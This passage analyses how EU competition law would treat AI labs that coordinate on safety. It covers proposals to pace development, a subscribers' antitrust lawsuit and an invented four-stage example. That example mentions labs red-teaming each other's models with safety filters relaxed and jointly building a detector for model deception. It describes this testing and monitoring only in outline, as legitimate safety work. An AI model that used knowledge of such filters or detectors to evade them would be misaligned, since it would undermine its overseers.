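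In November, Amodei instead proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of development generally. Diario TI adds that public bodies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release, and that a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. If a law required these measures, the labs would not need to agree on them with each other.

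The labs could even campaign together for such a law. The Commission's competition department had no objection when the carmakers prepared a common position on emission laws. But the labs could not use the campaign to agree on what each would do in the meantime. A lab that already keeps to a proposed speed limit should have decided independently to do so. Discussing who will comply early is also risky, as the carmakers' talks on that subject suggest.

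### Huijts and the subscribers' lawsuit

Huijts sees room under Article 101 for carefully structured talks on safety standards, but distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination designed to limit output or protect established companies. Labs might want such talks in Europe despite the AI Act, Huijts explains, because the Act's duties generally do not cover models used only for a company's internal research or tests run before a model is put on the market. The July 2026 incident happened during such tests.

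*Buist v. Anthropic*, the American subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow development, presents the opposite view. The subscribers filed it on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the alleged pact as an output restriction, in which the companies agreed how fast their products would improve and subscribers go on paying for products that improve more slowly than they should. This account needs some caution because Hetzscholdt credits the text to ChatGPT. The complaint reportedly relies on closely timed public statements and on a working group that had met since July.

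The lawsuit rests on allegations, and a working group on safety may have discussed only accidents and tests. Emails, meeting notes and release schedules would show whether it went further. The subscribers' theory would be easier to argue under EU law than under US law in one respect, because the Treaty expressly mentions limits on technical development and the Commission has already punished one such limit. European customers could bring a similar claim for damages in a national court.

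Huijts and the subscribers disagree less than it might seem, because the outcome depends on what the labs agreed to do, which is not public. If the labs only compared tests and each kept its own timetable, Huijts's argument would cover them and the subscribers would have no case. If they promised each other to slow down, that would be coordination to limit output, and Huijts's distinction would count against them.

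### Whether the carmakers are a fair comparison

It seems unfair to treat AI labs that agreed to release nothing dangerous like the carmakers, because the carmakers agreed to do less for the public than they could have, while the labs would be doing more. Someone who cares mainly about the outcome will find the comparison unconvincing.

The European Commission accepted that the smaller tanks the carmakers agreed on made cars lighter, which reduced fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions, and left more room for other parts. The companies could have presented their agreement as a climate measure, but the Commission still treated it as a restriction by object. These benefits did not excuse an agreement to stop competing in another respect, and a lab should expect the same response if it cites safety to justify an agreement to slow progress.

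In the older *CECED* case (1999), European washing machine manufacturers jointly raised a standard by agreeing to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission found that this restricted competition, since the companies could no longer offer those cheaper machines, but exempted the agreement because it saved buyers money and benefited the environment. *CECED* is a closer comparison for an agreement on minimum safeguards than the exhaust case. It is only moderately encouraging for the labs, because such an agreement may be lawful but would probably need the exemption.

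The washing-machine agreement also set a minimum standard, which manufacturers could exceed by as much as they liked. A limit on capability sets a maximum. It does not by itself make any lab more careful, since a company could stay just below the limit with poor safeguards, and it prevents a more careful company from going further. Altman and Brockman's second principle, under which a lab may pass a threshold once it shows that its safeguards are adequate, is closer to a minimum standard. But if competitors judged the evidence, they could keep a rival's product off the market by asking for more tests.

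The labs could argue that authorities have too little experience with AI safety agreements to call any of them restrictive by object. The Court reads that category strictly, so the argument is serious, but it is weaker for an outright limit on capability. The carmakers' case was also the first of its kind, and the Commission reduced the fines for that reason but still found a restriction by object.

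Labs also say they compete on safety. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had sought to make safety something AI companies compete on. In November he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. He wrote that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. If that is accurate, an agreement that fixed a common level of safety could weaken the competitive pressure he credits with raising it, even if the agreed level was high at first.

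Outsiders have reasons to be suspicious too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit established companies such as Anthropic. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of American antitrust experts (2026), most respondents opposed a special exemption for AI safety, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. Neither source shows that the labs are insincere. An authority cannot easily tell a sincere safety standard from a self-serving one by reading it, so it would probably look at who could already meet the standard when the labs adopted it.

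## Assessing one project from first grant to product

Labs have to apply the legal tests themselves before signing a safety agreement, whereas an authority usually applies them afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), companies are generally well placed to do this, since they are close to the facts and can consult the case law, past decisions and guidelines. AI labs are less well placed than most firms, because whether a joint project reduces competition to innovate depends partly on research that other labs keep secret.

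### What a wrong judgment costs

Under Article 101(2), an agreement that restricts competition and does not qualify for the exception is void. Courts generally strike out only the offending clauses if the rest of the research contract can stand without them. Nobody can enforce the void clauses, so if three labs agree to delay their models and one releases early, the other two cannot sue it, although all three can still be fined.

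The fine is capped at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous business year. Under its 2006 guidelines on fines, the Commission takes up to 30% of the company's yearly European sales of the products concerned and multiplies the result by the number of years the infringement lasted. For agreements that limit output, it adds 15 to 25% of one year's sales. Suppose a lab has €2 billion of such sales and a worldwide turnover of €30 billion. At a rate of 15% for both parts, a two-year agreement to limit output would lead to a fine of €900 million (€600 million plus the additional €300 million), well below the lab's cap of €3 billion. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company can be fined even if its lawyers wrongly told it that its conduct was lawful.

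Anyone who has lost money because of the infringement can also sue in a national court. Under a 2014 EU directive, courts presume that a cartel caused harm, and each member is generally liable for the whole loss, including the losses of its partners' customers. A court would still have to estimate the loss, which is difficult when the harm is that a better model came out a year late.

Claimants may not need much to bring a case. The four consumers in the American case against the labs sued six days after Amodei's September essay appeared. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint uses Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

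### When the facts change

A correct assessment can also become outdated, because it depends on facts that may change. The exception in Article 101(3) likewise applies only while the agreement meets all four conditions.

The European Commission accepts that an agreement requiring heavy investment before any return may fall outside Article 101(1), or qualify for the exception, for as long as the parties need to earn the money back. If the investment leads to a patented invention, this period will generally not outlast the patent. The rule fits safety research badly, because a lab that gives its findings away never planned to earn back what it spent.

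Later changes do not affect whether an irreversible step, such as abandoning a project for good, was lawful. This rule can protect a lab, but it should also count against one, although the Commission does not say so explicitly. If no outside projects existed on the day the lab closed its own, a rival that appears a year later does not make the closure lawful.

The protection covers only the irreversible step. If the agreement also provides for joint selling of the results, an authority can reassess the joint selling as the market develops.

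### An invented example

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Labs A, B and C sell general-purpose AI models and together have 70% of the EU market. Labs D and E have the rest. A university has one of the few academic groups able to study the internals of large models. Over three years, A, B and C go from funding this group to agreeing on which models they will release.

The three labs' combined market share is far above the 10% limit for agreements of minor importance. It is also above the block exemption's 25% limit, which applies wherever the research could improve the models they already sell. They therefore depend heavily on showing that they have not restricted competition in the first place.

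### Stage 1: grants for published research

Each of the three labs pays €2 million a year into a fund for research on how models represent concepts, such as the difference between a promise and a prediction. The university chooses the projects and publishes every paper as soon as it is ready. All three labs keep their own teams.

The labs compete, and each could easily afford the research alone, but neither fact matters much if the work is basic research. It almost certainly is, because the researchers want to know how something works and would be satisfied with a clear answer. The agreement therefore very probably falls outside Article 101(1), and assessments under that article are rarely more certain than this.

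They could not be sure if the contract barred the university group from working with D or E. The European Commission may withdraw the block exemption if an agreement leaves outsiders much less room to do research in the field because research capacity is scarce. D and E might find no other group to hire, so the clause would probably bring the agreement within Article 101(1).

### Stage 2: testing one another's models

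A year later, the labs write a shared suite of 400 tests for dangerous behaviour. They run it on one another's released models with some safety filters relaxed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with their own tests. Anyone can download the suite, and each lab publishes its results and keeps writing other tests.

No lab could relax a competitor's filters by itself, but each could have written the suite alone, so the argument that the labs could not act independently covers only half of the project. A stronger argument is that no lab has given up any testing. The answer then depends mainly on whether the labs exchange only the information that the tests require. If the testers receive only the model's version, its filter settings and the prompts that got past the filters, the project probably falls outside Article 101(1). This conclusion is fairly safe, but less so than the one about the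 grants, because it relies on reasoning from other industries.

This conclusion would no longer hold if the labs sent each other their planned launch dates along with the models. The labs do not need those dates to run the tests. Three companies with 70% of the market could use them to relax their own schedules, and an authority might well treat the exchange as a restriction by object.

The answer could also change without any new decision by the labs. Suppose that after two years most banks and hospitals ask every supplier for its score on the suite. If the labs then kept new versions to themselves, D and E would struggle to sell their models, and the labs could no longer rely on an assessment from the first year.

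### Stage 3: a joint detector

A and C have each built a prototype of a detector, a program that reads a model's internal activity for signs that the model is deceiving its user. Each expects to be using its detector in nine months. B, D and E have no comparable project. The three partners agree to develop A's prototype together, and each will build the result into its own models. C closes its detector team and moves most of the researchers to the joint project.

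The labs have combined two independent efforts that were both close to use, and no outsider is working on an alternative. This probably reduces competition to innovate appreciably, which is the deciding test. The facts resemble the Commission's example of two companies with rival prototypes of an electronic component, except that these labs are even closer to launch. The conclusion is the same even though each lab will use the detector separately.

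This is the least certain of the four answers, because it assumes that labs compete on how well they detect deception. If customers do not care about detection, they lose little when C closes its team. In addition, the Commission considers the market for a finished product only if the research concerns a key component of it and one of the parties has market power in that market. A detector could be a key component of a model that handles a bank's payments, but perhaps not of one that writes advertisements.

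The likely answer would change if D and E each had a detector project as strong as those of A and C and about as far along. The agreement would then reduce four efforts to three and would probably not restrict competition appreciably. If C could not restart its project, that conclusion would hold only if D and E had theirs on the day C closed its team. C would be wise to keep its code and a few researchers who know its design, so that it can resume the work if the assessment proves wrong.

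A detector that makes existing models more trustworthy looks much more like an improvement to those models than a product that meets an entirely new demand. The labs might still argue that the demand is new. If they were right, the block exemption would cover them whatever their market share, until an authority withdrew it. To withdraw it, the authority would have to prove both that the agreement restricted competition and that it failed one of the four conditions for exemption, and the withdrawal would apply only to the future.

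That leaves an individual defence under Article 101(3). C saves money by closing its team, but the European Commission would not expect this to benefit consumers unless the labs could show that the joint project was likely to finish sooner or had a better chance of success, and that this advantage outweighed the loss of a separate effort.

### Stage 4: a common score for release

The detector works, and the labs add it to their shared suite. They then agree that none of them will release a model that scores below 80 out of 100. The current models of A and B score 85. C has a model ready for sale that scores 76, so C has to hold it back.

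This agreement is about what the labs sell. Article 101(1) very probably applies to it, either as a restriction by object, because it delays a product's entry to the market, or because of its effects. It is not certain to be a restriction by object, since a minimum safety score is more like the washing-machine manufacturers' energy standard than a limit on capability. But to fall outside Article 101(1), the labs would also have to show that an agreement covering 70% of the market, which has already kept one model off it, has no appreciable effect. It is much less certain whether they could obtain an exemption.

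Even the Commission's relatively generous guidance on research gives delaying the market entry of products as an example of a restriction by object, so it may not help the parties much to argue that the release rule is the last step of a research project. The argument has some basis, because when a cooperation combines several activities, the Commission applies the guidance for the one at its "centre of gravity". That depends partly on where the cooperation started, and this one started with research.

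If EU law required every developer to reach 80 before releasing a model, the result would be reversed, because C would be obeying the law rather than giving up a choice of its own.

The release agreement does not make the university's papers or the early tests unlawful, but an authority investigating the agreement would want the minutes of the testing meetings to find out when the labs began to discuss releases. The labs would be in a better position if each stage had its own contract and a dated assessment that recorded who else was doing similar work.

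### Asking the Commission first

The three labs could ask the Commission for a guidance letter. Under the 2022 notice, the Commission may answer a question that neither the case law nor published guidance settles, if a public answer would be useful. It considers the economic importance of the products, the size of the investment, how common the practice is or may become, and whether the agreement serves EU priorities. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) objected that a company that meets the conditions may only apply and has no right to a letter.

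The grants would probably not qualify for informal guidance from the Commission, because the Guidelines already deal with basic research, but the shared tests and the detector are better candidates. The labs could ask before they started if their plans were well advanced, since the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. It will also normally refuse if a national court or a competition authority is already dealing with the agreement. A European customer's lawsuit over the detector could therefore prevent the labs from getting guidance, but the American lawsuit would not.

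The labs could cite von der Leyen's speech of September 2026 to show that their work serves EU priorities. Citing it might help get a request accepted, but the speech would not affect the answer.

Applicants have to support a request with all the relevant facts and documents and their own legal assessment. The European Commission keeps this information even if they withdraw the request, and may use it to open a case against them. This risk is small for the shared tests, but labs that had already adopted the release score would be handing over the evidence of a probable infringement. They can reduce the risk by first talking to the Commission's competition department informally and in confidence.

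### The letters of July 2025

The Commission issued its first two letters under the 2022 notice on 9 July 2025. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) adds that the Commission had apparently issued only two letters before then, both in 2020 and both about cooperation in health care during the pandemic.

BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and ThyssenKrupp asked for one of the 2025 letters. They wanted to form a group to negotiate licences for standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to comply with a standard such as 5G. The Commission had no concerns as long as the members accounted for no more than 15% of total demand for the relevant patents or standards. The group also had to stay open to other carmakers and parts suppliers, patent owners had to be free not to deal with it, and members could exchange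 only the information the negotiations required.

The 15% limit has already caused disagreement. According to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*, the German competition authority found in June 2024 that the group exceeded 15% in some cases. The authority still saw no significant risk of coordination, because the licence fees are usually less than 1% of the cost of making a car. ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* (2025) argues that car licensing is a separate market, in which the group would clearly exceed the limit. AI labs are likely to face similar arguments about whether their market is frontier models or all AI models.

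The other letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. The company wanted to join other operators in buying battery-electric vehicles for moving containers, and to agree technical specifications with them so that chargers from different suppliers would work together. The Commission set no market-share limit but required a cap on the volume of joint purchases. Each operator had to remain free to buy on its own, and the Commission again limited the exchange of information. The letter is valid for five years.

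Both agreements concern buying, so neither letter shows how the Commission would treat joint research by companies with 70% of a market. The conditions on openness and independence are easier to apply to research. The three labs could let D and E join the shared tests and leave every participant free to use other tests. The specifications for port equipment are the closest parallel, since they let suppliers' products work together without determining who buys what.

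The labs would have to ask for guidance early. Mondaq's *First Informal Guidance Letters On Sustainability-Related Agreements* estimates that each letter took about six to seven months. If A, B and C asked about the detector nine months before its planned use, they might have an answer only two or three months before that date. C would need to keep its own team working until then.

### What a letter protects against

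A letter mainly protects the applicants against fines from the Commission. In principle, the Commission will not fine them for anything they do in good faith reliance on the letter, as long as they gave accurate information and the facts have not materially changed. Under the notice, the Commission can still examine the same agreement again, and can change or revoke the letter if the public interest requires. Freshfields therefore goes further than the notice when it writes that the Commission will not take enforcement action while the companies respect the conditions.

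A letter from the Commission does not bind national competition authorities or courts, though they may take it into account. They could still find the agreement void, and customers could claim damages. The Court of Justice may also disagree with the Commission's reasoning. The letter has no legal force outside the EU, which matters for American labs that sell the same model everywhere.

The condition that the facts stay unchanged may be the hardest for AI labs to meet. Container vehicles will probably not change much in five years, but a letter about the detector could lose its value within months if D abandoned a rival project or C's market share doubled. The Commission can set a time limit or make a letter depend on particular facts, so a letter on AI research might be valid for one year, or only while at least two outside projects continued.

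As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had requested or received a letter about AI safety research. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026), a survey of the Commission's work in September and October, mentions none. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, a Turkish report from September, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying he was unaware of any contact from Anthropic about its proposal to slow AI development. He declined to comment on possible private contacts. A request could be pending, since the Commission publishes the letters it issues but not the requests it receives.

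The labs may soon have a suitable project to ask the Commission about. Business Today reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on an industry standards body for AI. If the body only wrote tests that any developer could use, its founders could describe it to the Commission before it began work and ask under what conditions it would fall outside Article 101(1).
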